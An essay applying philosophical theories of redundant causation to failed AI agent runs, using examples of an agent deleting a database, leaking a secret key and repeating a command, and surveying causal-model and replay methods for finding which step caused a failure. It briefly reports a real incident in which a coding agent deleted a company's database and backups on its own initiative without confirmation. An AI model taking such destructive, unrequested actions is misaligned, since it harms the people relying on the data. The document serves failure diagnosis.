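# Late preemption and overdetermination among the actions of one agent

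## Two steps that could each have caused the failure

In both overdetermination and preemption, two things happen that would each have been enough to produce an outcome, so the outcome would have occurred even without one of them. In overdetermination, the two have an equal claim to be a cause. In preemption, one causes the outcome and the other would have caused it otherwise. The preemption is late if the second process is still under way when the outcome occurs. Philosophers usually discuss these patterns with two people, such as two assassins with one victim, but they also occur among the actions of a single agent. The agent in the examples below is a computer program that runs on a language model. It issues a command, reads the result and issues the next. Its *run*, or trajectory, is the ordered record of its actions and of the states or observations between them. A *step* is one action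 at one position in the run.

### Three runs

Suppose an agent is tidying up a company's servers. At step 2, it schedules a job to delete a database at midnight. At step 5, which runs at 21:00, it deletes the database directly. The job still runs at midnight but has nothing to delete. The failure is that the database is gone at 08:00, when the staff need it.

The obvious way to find the cause is the *but-for test*, which counts a step as a cause if the failure would not have happened without it. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) call it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury lawsuits and trace the idea to Hume. Without step 5, the midnight job would have deleted the database, so it would still have been gone at 08:00. Without step 2, the database would still have been gone from 21:00. Neither step is a cause on this test. Yet the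 database would have been there in the morning if the agent had taken neither step, and almost anyone who read the log would readily say that step 5 destroyed it.

A failure always needs a time by which it must hold, because the time can change the result of the but-for test. If the failure were that the database is gone at 22:00, step 5 would pass the test, since without step 5 the database would have existed until the midnight job ran.

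Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, had an outage of more than 30 hours after a coding agent erased its database and then the backups. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent did so on its own initiative, without asking for confirmation. The deletion case adds a scheduled job waiting in reserve to this kind of incident.

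In the leak case, the backup cause comes earlier in the causal chain. At step 2 an agent writes a secret key, which unlocks a paid service, into a configuration file. At step 5 it pastes the same key into a test script, and at step 9 it publishes both files in a single upload. The failure is that the key is public when the run ends. If the agent had skipped either step 2 or step 5, the other file would still have exposed the key, so these two steps are redundant and neither passes the but-for test. Step 9 does pass, because nobody outside would have seen the key if the agent had not published the files.

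The simplest case is a repeated command. At step 2 an agent makes a folder public, and at step 5 it issues the same command again, which changes nothing. The failure is that the folder is public when the run ends. Each step is redundant, because the other would make the folder public without it. Repeated actions also occur in practice, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) lists loops of them among the recurring faults that Bouzenia and colleagues identified across 120 agent runs.

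### Redundancy and its kinds

The philosopher David Lewis (1986) gave the standard definition of this pattern in the postscripts to his paper *Causation*. Two events are redundant causes of a third if all three occur and the third would also have occurred with either of the first two alone, but not if both had been absent. Two steps in a run are therefore redundant if removing either one alone leaves the failure in place and removing both prevents it. This criterion identifies pairs for which the but-for test is uninformative, but it doesn't settle which of the two steps, if either, really caused the failure.

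Lewis divides redundancy by whether anything favors one step over the other as the cause. In *overdetermination*, each step is enough to cause the failure, and neither stops the other from working. (Some writers confusingly use the word for all redundancy.) In *preemption*, one step (the preempting step) causes the failure, and the other (the preempted step) would have caused it if the first had not occurred.

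The stock example has two children, Suzy and Billy, and some rocks. The philosopher Sara Bernstein, in *What Causally Insensitive Events Tell us About Overdetermination*, runs it in three versions:

- Both rocks hit a window at precisely the same moment, and either would have shattered it. This is overdetermination.
- Suzy throws before Billy is going to, and Billy, disheartened, never throws. This is *early preemption*: one process cuts off the other before the outcome happens.
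- Both throw, but Suzy's rock is faster and shatters the window before Billy's can touch it. This is *late preemption*: one process brings about the outcome before the other can finish.

In "late preemption", "late" describes when the spare process fails, not which step in a run comes later. In ordinary cases, as Lewis (2000) explains in *Causation as Influence*, the outcome itself prevents the last stages of the spare process. For example, Billy's rock arrives where the glass used to be and meets only flying shards. Lewis came to think "late cutting" would have been a better name.

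The deletion case is late preemption in this sense, because nothing interferes with the midnight job until the database is gone, which leaves the job with nothing to do. Step 5 is the preempting step and step 2 the preempted one. The preemption would be early if the agent at step 5 instead issued one command that first cancelled the scheduled job and then deleted the database. The job would then be stopped before the failure occurred. The but-for test would give the same result as before, since without step 5 the job would have run at midnight. But between the cancellation and the deletion, whether the database survived would depend only on the deletion. Late preemption has no such moment, which is much of why theories of causation have had more trouble with it.

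The leak case is overdetermination, because the same upload publishes both copies of the key and neither copy interferes with the other. Someone might object that two published copies make a different leak from one, so each step contributed its share to the leak that actually occurred. Bernstein answers a parallel objection about two rocks breaking a window by supposing that the glass is wired to an alarm. Two rocks may shatter the window more forcefully than one, but the alarm sounds the same either way, so the rocks overdetermine its sounding. The same is true of the key being public, since one copy is enough to make it public and a second doesn't change that.

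The repeated-command case is harder to classify. It looks like preemption by step 2, which had already opened the folder before step 5 began. But in *A Closer Look at Trumping*, Bernstein argues that the classification of a similar pair of duplicate commands depends on the internal workings of the mechanism that receives them.

Lewis held that only preemption cases can refute a theory of causation, because only there is it clear what result the theory should give. A test that fails to single out step 5 in the deletion case is therefore wrong. In cases of overdetermination, he thought it unclear whether each event is a cause or neither is, though if neither is, the two together can still count as one. Schaffer (2003) argues in *Overdetermining Causes* that each rock is a cause by itself, partly because each throw does what causes do. For instance, knowing of one accurate throw is enough to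 predict that the window will break, and mentioning that throw is enough to explain why it broke. The same holds for either copy of the key, given that the agent goes on to publish. The argument is respectable, but other philosophers reject its conclusion, so it doesn't refute a test that counts steps 2 and 5 of the leak case as a cause only when taken together. A test that counts just one of the two steps as a cause would be wrong on any of these views.

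### Causal models and interventions

Claims about what would have happened without a step are easier to check in a *causal model*. A causal model is a set of variables, each standing for something that can turn out in more than one way, together with one structural equation per variable that fixes its value from the values of others or from circumstances outside the model. Halpern and Hitchcock use a forest fire. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if not, let ML be 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and let F be 1 if the forest burns. If either source of flame is enough, then

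$$F = \max(L, ML)$$

F is the maximum of L and ML, so F is 1 if either of them is 1. The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language, where the right side sets the left side and not the reverse. For example, a fire that starts some other way does not make lightning strike.

An *intervention* replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves all the other equations alone. The modeller then works out the result. Suppose that lightning struck and the match fell, so that F = max(1, 1) = 1. Setting ML to 0 gives max(1, 0) = 1, and setting L to 0 gives max(0, 1) = 1, so the forest still burns in both cases. Setting both to 0 gives 0. These results express the definition of redundancy in arithmetic form. If a fire needed both sources, the equation would be F = min(L, ML), setting either variable to 0 would prevent the fire, and lightning and match would each be a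 but-for cause. Permanent data loss has this second form when it requires deleting both a database and its backups.

Halpern and Hitchcock stress that the equation by itself doesn't determine what caused a particular fire, or whether there was one. It describes only what would happen under each setting of the variables. With one variable for each redundant step and one for the failure, the same max equation fits the deletion case, the repeated-command case and (once the agent publishes) the leak case. It therefore can't show why step 5 destroyed the database while the two copies of the key have the same causal status. The model needs further variables for what happened between the steps and the failure. Halpern and Hitchcock hold that the choice of variables is partly subjective, although the world determines the right equations once the modeller has chosen the variables.

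### Cause, blame and repair

"Which step caused the failure?" is easy to run together with two neighbouring questions, who is to blame and what to fix.

A standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001, revised 2024) separates cause from blame. Someone goes on holiday, nobody waters the flowers, and they die. They would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen had watered them, but most people name only the gardener as a cause. Philosophers disagree about whether the Queen's omission fails to be a cause or is merely a cause not worth mentioning. The gardener stands out because watering the flowers was the gardener's job, but whose job it was is not part of the but-for test. Blame is also a poor guide to which of two redundant acts caused the outcome. Billy meant to break the window just as much as Suzy did, and his slower throw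 does little to excuse him.

The steps to repair can also differ from the steps that caused the failure. In the deletion case, step 5 caused the loss, but keeping the database until 08:00 would have required stopping both steps. In the leak case, stopping step 9 would have been enough. But if the user had asked the agent to publish the files, the sensible repair would be to keep keys out of files at steps 2 and 5 and leave step 9 unchanged, even though it is the only but-for cause of the three.

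### When one agent takes both steps

Two steps of one run are seldom as independent as Suzy's and Billy's throws can be, because by step 5 the agent usually has the record of step 2 in its context. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) includes this dependence in a causal model of a whole run. The agent draws each action from a state that includes the full message history, so after an intervention on one step, it chooses every later action again.

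"Without step 2" therefore has two readings. In a *frozen replay*, every later action stays as recorded, and the deletion case comes out as described above. In a *regenerated replay*, the agent chooses its later actions again. Suppose the agent deleted the database at 21:00 because it saw the scheduled job and inferred that nobody needed the data. Without step 2, step 5 might not happen, in which case the database survives and step 2 is a but-for cause. The redundancy exists only if the later steps are held fixed, so the three cases here assume a frozen replay unless stated otherwise.

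On the standard reading of what-if claims, supposing that step 5 didn't happen changes only what comes after it. The past stays fixed, including the scheduling of the midnight job. This is easier to forget with one agent than with two, because both deletions might come from one mistake, such as misreading the production database as a test copy at step 1. One might then infer that an agent that held back at 21:00 must have read the label correctly and so would never have scheduled the midnight job, which would make step 5 a but-for cause. Lewis called this kind of reasoning backtracking, and the standard reading excludes it. However, if the misreading did lead to both steps, it may itself pass the but-for test, because correcting it would remove both deletions.

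When a single agent issues both commands, there are no two people to divide the blame between, and which command took effect first hardly affects whether the developer or the operator should answer for the lost data. Ranking the steps still matters for finding and fixing the fault. According to Shah, what to fix depends on which step caused the failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) gives similar reasons, namely debugging, auditing and improving the agent, and assumes that a single early decision introduces the error. *ReCast* (2026), a method for ranking the steps of failed runs, makes a related assumption precise. It defines a step as a *decisive* error if replacing it with a corrective action and running the system on from there turns failure into success, and it treats the earliest such step as the unique root cause.

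The deletion case fits that definition poorly. If correcting a step means only leaving out its deletion, with the agent's other steps unchanged, no single correction saves the database and the run has no root cause. If a correction may do more, such as locking the database against all deletion at step 2, step 2 becomes the root cause, although the job it scheduled never deleted anything. A developer who trusts that label will put a safeguard on the scheduler and may leave the direct delete command unchanged.

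## Modelling the run

Applying a causal test to a run requires first turning the log into a causal model, and the choice of model often decides the verdict. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl make every causal claim relative to a model. They don't consider this a defect, since people who disagree about a cause can then argue about which model describes the events better. In the deletion case, they could disagree about which intermediate events get a variable, how the model handles time, what counts as the same failure, and whether the agent's later action depended on its earlier one.

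### Intermediate events

Let $S$ be 1 if the agent schedules the job at step 2, $D$ be 1 if it deletes the database at step 5, and $F$ be 1 if the database is gone at 08:00. The coarse model is the earlier max equation in logical notation, with $\lor$ for "or":

$$F = S \lor D$$

The fine model adds two variables. $G$ is 1 if the database is gone at 21:00, and $J$ is 1 if the midnight job deletes it. With $\land$ for "and" and $\lnot$ for "not", the equations are

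$$G = D, \qquad J = S \land \lnot G, \qquad F = G \lor J$$

The job deletes the database only if the agent scheduled the job and the database still exists. In the actual run, $S$ and $D$ are both 1, so $G$ is 1, $J$ is 0 and $F$ is 1.

The two models give the same results for everything the coarse one covers. Substituting for $G$ and $J$ gives $F = D \lor (S \land \lnot D)$, which simplifies to $S \lor D$. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) calls a larger model a *conservative extension* of a smaller one if each old variable takes the same value in both models under every setting of the other old variables. He proves that every what-if claim that mentions only the old variables then has the same truth value in both models.

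The coarse model is correct but incomplete. A test that uses only the two steps and the outcome cannot distinguish late preemption from overdetermination. In the coarse model, $F$ is 0 when $S$ and $D$ are both 0, and 1 in the other three combinations. Exchanging the labels $S$ and $D$ leaves the values of $F$ unchanged, and the actual values are still 1 and 1, so the relabelled problem is identical to the original. A test that counted $D$ as a cause and $S$ as a non-cause would have to reverse its answer after the exchange, and so give two answers to the same problem. It must therefore treat the steps alike, whether it counts both as causes, neither, or only the pair. The leak case, once the agent publishes, has the same four combinations and the same actual values, so the test must return the same verdict there.

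Rerunning the commands with one or both steps removed doesn't help if the investigator records only whether the database is gone at 08:00, because the reruns just reproduce the four combinations.

The order of the steps, which the log always contains, does not break the tie. If step 2 had scheduled the job for 20:00 instead of midnight, the steps would have come in the same order, with the same equation and the same values, but the job would have destroyed the database and step 5 would have found nothing to delete.

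The argument does not apply to the fine model, because swapping $S$ and $D$ changes its equations. Halpern and Hitchcock distinguish variables that create a new path in a model from those that only lengthen an existing one, such as a small brush fire added between the lightning and the forest fire. Adding $G$ and $J$ creates a new path, from $D$ through $G$ and $J$ to $F$, along which step 5 stops the job. Halpern and Pearl conclude that to argue for preemption, one needs a model with a variable whose value would have been different if the other candidate had been the cause. In a shooting with two gunmen, this might be the side on which the bullet entered the body. In the deletion case it is $J$, which is 0 and would have been 1 if the job had done the deleting.

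Some ways of adding such a variable are illegitimate, or nearly so. Halpern and Pearl consider giving the bottle three values (whole, broken by Suzy's rock, broken by Billy's) and object that whoever sets the value must already know the cause. A variable for "deleted by step 5" has the same flaw. Halpern gives a subtler example, which can be adapted to the database. Let $Q$ be 1 if the job is waiting in the scheduler's queue, with $Q = S$ and $F = G \lor J \lor Q$. $F$ still has the correct value for every setting of $S$ and $D$. But if $G$ and $J$ are set to 0 while $S$ stays at 1, the database survives in the fine model and disappears in the model with $Q$, although nothing deleted it. Adding $Q$ gives step 2 a way of destroying data that it never had. The investigator therefore has to check a new variable against the most detailed model already accepted, since a check against the coarse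 one would not rule out $Q$.

Legitimate additions to a model can change its verdicts too. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) gives a doorbell example in which two logically equivalent models yield different causes, although they differ only in a variable defined from two others. Halpern proves that, under the definition of cause that he and Pearl built on these models, a series of conservative extensions can switch an event from cause to non-cause and back without end. He doesn't think this matters much in practice, because switching back to a cause depends on new variables taking abnormal values. If the definition considers only sufficiently normal possibilities, an extension can (under some further assumptions) turn a cause into a non-cause but never the reverse. This suggests a rough stopping rule of leaving out variables that would matter only in freak circumstances.

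### Time

Halpern and Pearl raise an objection to their own version of the fine model. What stops Billy's rock from hitting an intact bottle is that the bottle has already shattered, whoever did it, so a model with one variable for each child's hit may have the answer built in. They reply with a time-indexed model adapted from earlier work by Pearl. Suzy throws at time $t_1$, Billy throws at $t_2$, and someone finds the bottle shattered at $t_3$. Let $T_i$ be 1 if anyone throws at $t_i$, $H_i$ be 1 if a rock hits the intact bottle then, and $B_i$ be 1 if the bottle is shattered by then. The same two equations hold at every time:

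$$H_i = T_i \land \lnot B_{i-1}, \qquad B_i = B_{i-1} \lor H_i$$

The bottle starts whole, so $B_0 = 0$. Suzy's throw gives $H_1 = 1$ and $B_1 = 1$. Billy's throw gives $H_2 = 1 \land \lnot 1 = 0$, and the bottle stays shattered through $t_3$.

None of these variables records whose rock hit the bottle. The equations treat all throws alike, and Suzy's differs from Billy's only in that the bottle was still whole when she threw.

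The database works the same way. The three times are 21:00, midnight and 08:00, and $T_i$ means "a delete command runs", $H_i$ means "the command removes the database" and $B_i$ means "the database is gone". Then $T_1 = D$, $T_2 = S$ and $T_3 = 0$, and the equations reduce to the fine model, with $B_1$ replacing $G$ and $H_2$ replacing $J$. This is a decent answer to the charge of building in the verdict, because $G$ and $J$ follow from the ordinary fact that a delete command can only remove what is still there. If the agent schedules the job for 20:00 instead, the times change but the general equations don't, and the job's command removes the database.

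The time-indexed model can also represent events that the fine model leaves out. Suppose the agent restored the database from a backup at 22:00. If the equation for $B_i$ includes a term for restoring, then in the model the database exists again just before midnight and the job deletes it after all.

*Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of model into a general system in which an intervention must specify when it happens as well as what it changes. Blocking deletion at 21:00 and blocking it at midnight are then separate interventions. Locking the database all night combines them, so it saves the data when neither would alone. The paper's rock-throwing example also shows why the model needs a term for persistence. The example runs the coarse equation forward in time, with each effect appearing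 one step after its cause. Suzy throws at step 2 and Billy at step 4, and the computed sequence has the bottle shattered at step 3, whole at step 4 and shattered again at step 5. In a database model without a persistence term, the data would likewise reappear before midnight, and the preempted midnight deletion would also succeed.

### What counts as the same failure

The four combinations of the two steps look different depending on when someone checks for the database:

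| | Gone at 21:00, just after step 5 | Gone just after midnight | Gone at 08:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | yes | yes | yes |
| Without step 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Without step 5 | no | yes | yes |
| Without both | no | no | no |

If we define the failure as "gone at 21:00", its equation is $F_{21} = D$, so step 5 is a but-for cause and there is no redundancy to explain. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) treats a case of two assassins this way. One shoots, the other shoots a few moments later regardless, and the first shot causes an early death. The paper argues that nobody would regard an immediate death and a death in 100 years as the same event.

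For the database, the move is reasonable if somebody needed the data between 21:00 and midnight, but irrelevant if nobody did. The staff arrive at 08:00 and would find the same thing with or without step 5. Halpern and Pearl insist that Suzy's throw is a cause even of outcomes like this. In their example, Joe can't drink his chocolate cocktail from the broken bottle on Tuesday night, but he would have been disappointed at the same time and in the same way if Suzy hadn't thrown.

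Describing the failure by its time can also bring in causes that don't belong. Halpern and Pearl discuss a case from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett in which heavy rain in April keeps a forest from burning in May, and lightning then burns it in June. On their analysis the rain is a cause of the June fire but not a cause of the fire. Likewise, if an agent had postponed a scheduled deletion from 22:00 to midnight and done nothing else, the postponement would be a but-for cause of "deleted at midnight" and no cause at all of "gone at 08:00". The finer the description, the more of these there are. If the failure included the exact contents of every server log, then step 2 would be a but-for cause, because of the error line that its job left at midnight. (David Lewis called events described this finely fragile.)

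Self-driving cars raise the same problem in a practical form. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, study a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track full of obstacles. When it crashes, they look for the smallest set of obstacles that still produces the same crash with the others removed. They count two crashes as the same if the car hits the same obstacle. Counting any crash as the same would be too loose. In one of their examples, the car still crashes after they remove an obstacle, but it crashes differently, so the remaining obstacles don't explain the original crash. Requiring an identical trajectory would be too strict, because almost any change to the obstacles would produce a different outcome and no smaller set could explain the crash. In 32 crashes on tracks with 6 to 15 obstacles, the smallest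 sufficient set typically had two or three obstacles.

Sorting by obstacle works for the car because the obstacle it hit isn't necessarily the whole explanation. Another obstacle may have diverted it there. In the deletion case, sorting losses by which command removed the database looks similar but comes close to naming the cause in the description of the failure, as with the three-valued bottle. Sorting by what was lost, or by when the loss began to matter, avoids this.

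### Whether the later action responds to the earlier one

Elimelech and colleagues point out that an obstacle can change the car's path only by changing what the sensors detect and therefore what the controller does next, so they exclude obstacles that the car had not yet observed when it crashed. Similarly, step 2 of an agent's run can influence the choice of step 5 only through something the agent reads. The models so far leave out this route and take $D$ as an external input.

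If the agent deletes the database only because it saw the scheduled job, the model needs one more equation:

$$D = S$$

The other equations stay the same. Setting $S$ to 0 now makes every other variable 0, so step 2 passes the but-for test in a regenerated replay. Step 5 is not a but-for cause, because setting $D$ to 0 leaves $S$ at 1, so $J$ becomes 1 and the job deletes the database at midnight.

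Step 5 fails the test, which is odd because it is the step that deleted the data. The verdict on step 2 is less odd than it looks, because step 2 contributed to the loss by prompting step 5, even though its scheduled job accomplished nothing. A developer who accepts this model should look at how the agent reasons from a schedule to a deletion, since the scheduler did no harm.

Halpern and Pearl have already used equations of this kind to model a patient whom one doctor treats on Monday and a second doctor would treat on Tuesday only if the first had not. Their model has an arrow from the Monday treatment to the Tuesday treatment, and the method is the same even though the Tuesday variable represents someone's decision.

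Treating $D$ as independent of $S$ can mean two things that are easily confused. It can be a claim that the agent would have deleted the database at 21:00 whether or not it had scheduled a job. Or it can be a decision to hold $D$ at 1 while changing $S$, whatever the agent would have done. A frozen replay holds $D$ at 1, so the database is gone at 08:00 even if $D = S$ is true of the agent. A regenerated replay sets only $S$ and does not hold $D$ fixed.

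Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, calls it contentious to hold an action fixed against its own equation, though he accepts doing so for the sake of his argument. His example is a voter who always votes the opposite of someone else. To show that the other person's vote mattered, one may have to suppose that it changes while the contrarian's vote stays the same, which contradicts everything the model contains about the contrarian. Holding $D$ at 1 when $S$ is 0 is awkward in the same way if $D = S$ is true, because it means imagining an agent that deletes the database without the only reason it had to do so.

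Some formal methods make this choice implicitly. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) evaluates what-if claims by looking at the runs most similar to the actual one. In its elevator example, similarity depends only on the actions. A run that changes the opening moves and keeps all later ones therefore counts as closer than a run that changes moves throughout, even if the elevator ends up on different floors. By this measure, a run without step 2 but with step 5 is closer to the actual run than one that lacks both. The measure thus favours treating later actions as independent, unless the modeller excludes such runs beforehand, as the equation $D = S$ would.

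A language model that samples its actions will rarely follow $D = S$ exactly. It might sometimes delete the database even without the schedule. *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation* (Gladyshev, Alechina and Logan, 2026) allows for this with equations that permit several next values, so that a run becomes a tree of possible continuations. It counts a set of variable settings at given steps as a cause if some change to those settings prevents the outcome on every branch and no smaller part of the set would suffice. If $D$ can be either 0 or 1 when $S$ is 0, removing step 2 leaves a branch on which the database is still lost, so step 2 is not a cause by itself, and neither is step 5. Together they are a joint cause, just as they would be if the agent's later choice did not depend on the earlier one. This standard is demanding for an agent that would almost never have deleted the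 database without the schedule, since a single unlikely branch is enough to stop step 2 from being a cause by itself.

### The leak and the repeated command

In the leak case, let $K_1$ be 1 if the agent writes the key into the configuration file, $K_2$ be 1 if it pastes the key into the test script, and $P$ be 1 if it publishes the files. The key is public when the run ends if

$$F = P \land (K_1 \lor K_2)$$

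A finer model gives each published copy its own variable, with $L_1 = P \land K_1$, $L_2 = P \land K_2$ and $F = L_1 \lor L_2$. This time the extra detail does not break the tie, because swapping the labels 1 and 2 leaves the equations unchanged, both copies became public, and no path runs from either file to the publication of the other. The steps still overdetermine the failure, and the modeller can now base that conclusion on these facts rather than on a lack of detail.

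The agent's own choices can also change which steps count as causes in this case. Suppose the agent copied the key at step 5 from the configuration file it wrote at step 2. Then $K_2 = K_1$, the equation for the failure reduces to $F = P \land K_1$, and step 2 is a but-for cause while step 5 is not.

For the repeated command, let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be 1 if the agent issues the command to make the folder public at steps 2 and 5. The coarse model is $F = R_1 \lor R_2$, with the symmetry that the proof exploits. Now add a variable for whether each command changed anything. The folder starts out private, so

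$$C_1 = R_1, \qquad C_2 = R_2 \land \lnot C_1, \qquad F = C_1 \lor C_2$$

These are the equations of the deletion case with the steps in the opposite roles, so step 2 looks like the preempting step.

But Bernstein's point about the receiving mechanism applies here. Some systems rewrite the setting with each command, so the setting in force always comes from the latest command. Let $W_2$ be 1 if the setting in force comes from step 5, and $W_1$ be 1 if it comes from step 2. Then $W_2 = R_2$, $W_1 = R_1 \land \lnot W_2$ and $F = W_1 \lor W_2$. In the actual run $W_2$ is 1 and $W_1$ is 0, so step 5 now looks like the preempting step. Both fine models are conservative extensions of the coarse one, so we can't use the commands and the final state of the folder to choose between them.

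For several examples that philosophers had offered as counterexamples to his and Pearl's definition, Halpern tells a second story that fits the same equations but prompts a different judgment about the causes. In most of them, he then adds variables for the mechanism to distinguish the two stories.

A model can also leave out part of the mechanism if a variable has too few values. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss soldiers who receive the same order from a sergeant and a major, and who would obey the major if the orders conflicted. A model in which each officer either orders a march or stays silent can't represent that rule, so they add a third value for some other order. The corresponding value of $R_2$ would be a command to make the folder private, which would override step 2. With only "public" and "no command" available, the model can't show that step 5 took precedence over step 2.

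### What the log can support

The evidence for $J = 0$ may well lie outside the run. The agent finishes its work in the evening and the job fails at midnight, so the agent's transcript will show it scheduling the job and deleting the database, but not what happened when the job ran. The scheduler's log should contain an error from the job reporting that the database was missing. Failing that, a database log that records the deletion at 21:00 and no later restoration is enough, since the job can't have deleted a database that no longer existed.

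The order of the steps depends on which time zone each timestamp uses. If the scheduler runs on Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) and the database log uses New York time in winter, "midnight" in the schedule is 19:00 in the log. The job would then have run two hours before step 5, which would reverse which step preempts the other.

The investigator has to get the description of the failure from the people who needed the data, for instance from the time of the first failed query, because no log determines it. The investigator should settle this description before looking at the steps. Otherwise it is too easy to pick the hour that gives the expected verdict.

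The evidence for $D = S$ is weaker than the evidence for the other choices. The log can show that the agent listed the scheduled jobs just before step 5, or that it wrote "already marked for deletion" as its reason, but the agent may not have acted on what it read, and the reason it wrote may have made no difference. Running the agent again without step 2 tests the equation more directly. In the leak case, a command at step 5 that reads the key from the configuration file is good evidence for $K_2 = K_1$. In the folder case, a system response of "no change" to the second command supports the model with $C_2$, and a new modification time that matches step 5 supports the model with $W_2$.

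Sometimes none of these records exist. Dyrkolbotn proposes a default for those cases, on the principle that preemption requires proof. An event that looks like a cause should count as one unless the actual value of some variable that is not itself a cause shows that something blocked the event. In the deletion case, $J = 0$ shows this. If all the logs from that night were lost except the agent's two commands, step 2 would count as a cause alongside step 5 under Dyrkolbotn's rule.

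## Detecting and classifying the redundancy

*Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System* (Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2025) gives a test that finds redundant pairs of actions and a typology that sorts them. In the paper, "overdetermination" covers every kind of redundancy, including preemption. An investigator who can rerun an agent's log can apply the test mechanically, but classifying a pair takes more judgement because small modelling choices can change its type.

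### The four-run test

The test uses a *labelled transition system*, a map of the states the world can be in and the events that lead from one state to the next. A *policy* specifies which events occur in each state at each time, so a policy and a starting state determine a single run. To remove a step, the investigator deletes it from the policy and computes the run again.

Take two steps $a$ and $b$ and an effect that occurred at time $t$. Let $E(X)$ be 1 if the effect still occurs at $t$ after the investigator removes the steps in $X$, and 0 if it doesn't. The pair is redundant if

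$$E(\varnothing) = 1, \quad E(\{a\}) = 1, \quad E(\{b\}) = 1, \quad E(\{a, b\}) = 0$$

The four values come from the actual run, the run without $a$, the run without $b$, and the run without both.

Both steps must also be *simply omissible*, meaning that the system always allows the same transition without that step and with every other event unchanged. Some events fail this condition because the model makes them mandatory, so there is no run without them to compare. Others can be absent only if something else replaces them. For example, a driver who can't go straight must turn left if they don't turn right. An agent framework that requires a command on every turn has the same problem, and the test result then depends on the replacement command. A command that does nothing is probably the safest choice.

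Removing a step takes some care in the leak case too. Suppose step 2 created the configuration file as well as writing the key into it. If the investigator removes the whole step, the upload at step 9 might abort because the file is missing, and step 2 would look like a but-for cause. Removing only the key and keeping the file would show the redundancy.

A policy also covers states that the actual run never reached, so it can represent either kind of replay. Sarmiento and colleagues build their policy from a fixed plan, in which each event happens at its planned time if its preconditions hold, and this gives a frozen replay. If the policy instead has the agent delete the database only after seeing the scheduled job, the replay is regenerated, and steps 2 and 5 fail the test.

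Testing one pair takes four runs, so the time needed grows linearly with the number of time steps. Testing every pair takes time proportional to the number of time steps multiplied by the square of the number of events. A run of 50 steps requires at most 50 reruns with one step missing and 1,225 with two missing. If removing a step by itself prevents the effect, the investigator can skip every pair that includes it, because that step can't belong to a redundant pair.

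These figures assume a deterministic system. If a language model samples its later actions afresh, each rerun has to be repeated multiple times. Even a frozen replay of the deletion case needs a copy of the servers and a simulated clock that runs forward to 08:00.

### Six types of redundancy

The deletion case and the leak case give the same four results, so telling them apart requires knowing what happened between the steps and the failure. Sarmiento and colleagues use *causal paths*, which are chains of events from a step to the effect in which each event helps to trigger the next. Each step has a path to the effect when the other is absent, and the typology depends on what happens to the two paths when both steps are present.

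If only one path survives, the case is preemption. The preemption is early if an event on the surviving path stopped the other path, and late if the effect itself stopped it. If both paths survive, the type depends on which finishes first and on whether they use the same *support*, a minimal set of facts that is enough to trigger the effect.

One example is an electric chair that works like a firing squad, in which several people act so that nobody can tell who killed the prisoner. The circuit has a voltage source and two switches in parallel. Current reaches the prisoner if the source is on and at least one switch is closed, so there are two supports, "source on and switch 1 closed" and "source on and switch 2 closed". Ropes, pulleys and gears connect the executioners to the switches, which gives each path time to fail.

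| Type | What becomes of the second path | In the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Early preemption | An event on the first path stops it | The first mechanism jams the second before it can close its switch |
| Late preemption | The effect stops it | The prisoner is dead before the second switch can deliver any current |
| Synchronous duplicative | It finishes at the same time as the first, with a different support | Both switches close at the same moment |
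| Asynchronous duplicative | It finishes after the first, with a different support | One switch closes, then the other, and then the source comes on |
| Symmetric | It finishes at the same time as the first, with the same support | Both mechanisms close the same switch at the same moment |
| Trumping | It finishes after the first, with the same support | The second mechanism pushes a switch that the first has already closed |

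The division between the first two rows and the rest matters most for ranking the steps. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) draws much the same division. Sarmiento and colleagues call a definition of cause *sensitive* to preemption if it counts only the step whose path survives, and sensitive to duplicative and symmetric cases if it counts both steps. They prove that one definition based on sufficient conditions has both properties, but they set no standard for trumping.

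The typology assumes that each step has just one path to the effect. It also needs a prior account of which events cause which facts, and Sarmiento and colleagues deliberately leave that account open. Theorists who disagree about causation can therefore all use the typology, but not to settle their disagreement. They will seldom disagree about neighbouring log entries, such as a delete command and a missing database.

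Dyrkolbotn also leaves the theory of causation open but uses the labels differently, defining an overdetermining cause as anything that the chosen theory counts as a cause and that fails the but-for test. Step 5 of the deletion case would be an overdetermining cause on any theory that gets the case right, although most philosophers would call it a preempting cause.

### The deletion case and the time of the effect

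The four-run test checks whether the effect occurs at one fixed time. The pair fails the test if the effect is the removal of the database at 21:00, because without step 5 the removal happens at midnight, but it passes if the effect is that the staff's first query fails at 08:00.

If the effect is the failed query, however, the typology classifies the deletion case as *early* preemption, because the removal at 21:00 stops the midnight job and is one event on the path from step 5 to the failed query. The preemption is late only if the removal itself is the effect, but then the pair doesn't pass the test.

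Any other case of late preemption would have the same problem, because the definitions of redundancy and late preemption, taken literally, are incompatible. The four-run test requires the second path to produce the effect at $t$ when it operates alone. All the events on that path must therefore happen before $t$, and an effect that occurs at $t$ can't stop any of them. In the circuit, the prisoner would die slightly later without the first switch.

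The simplest repair is to ask whether the effect occurs *by* a deadline. The database is removed by 08:00 in every run with at least one deletion, so the pair passes the test. The preemption is late because the removal at 21:00 leaves the midnight job with nothing to do.

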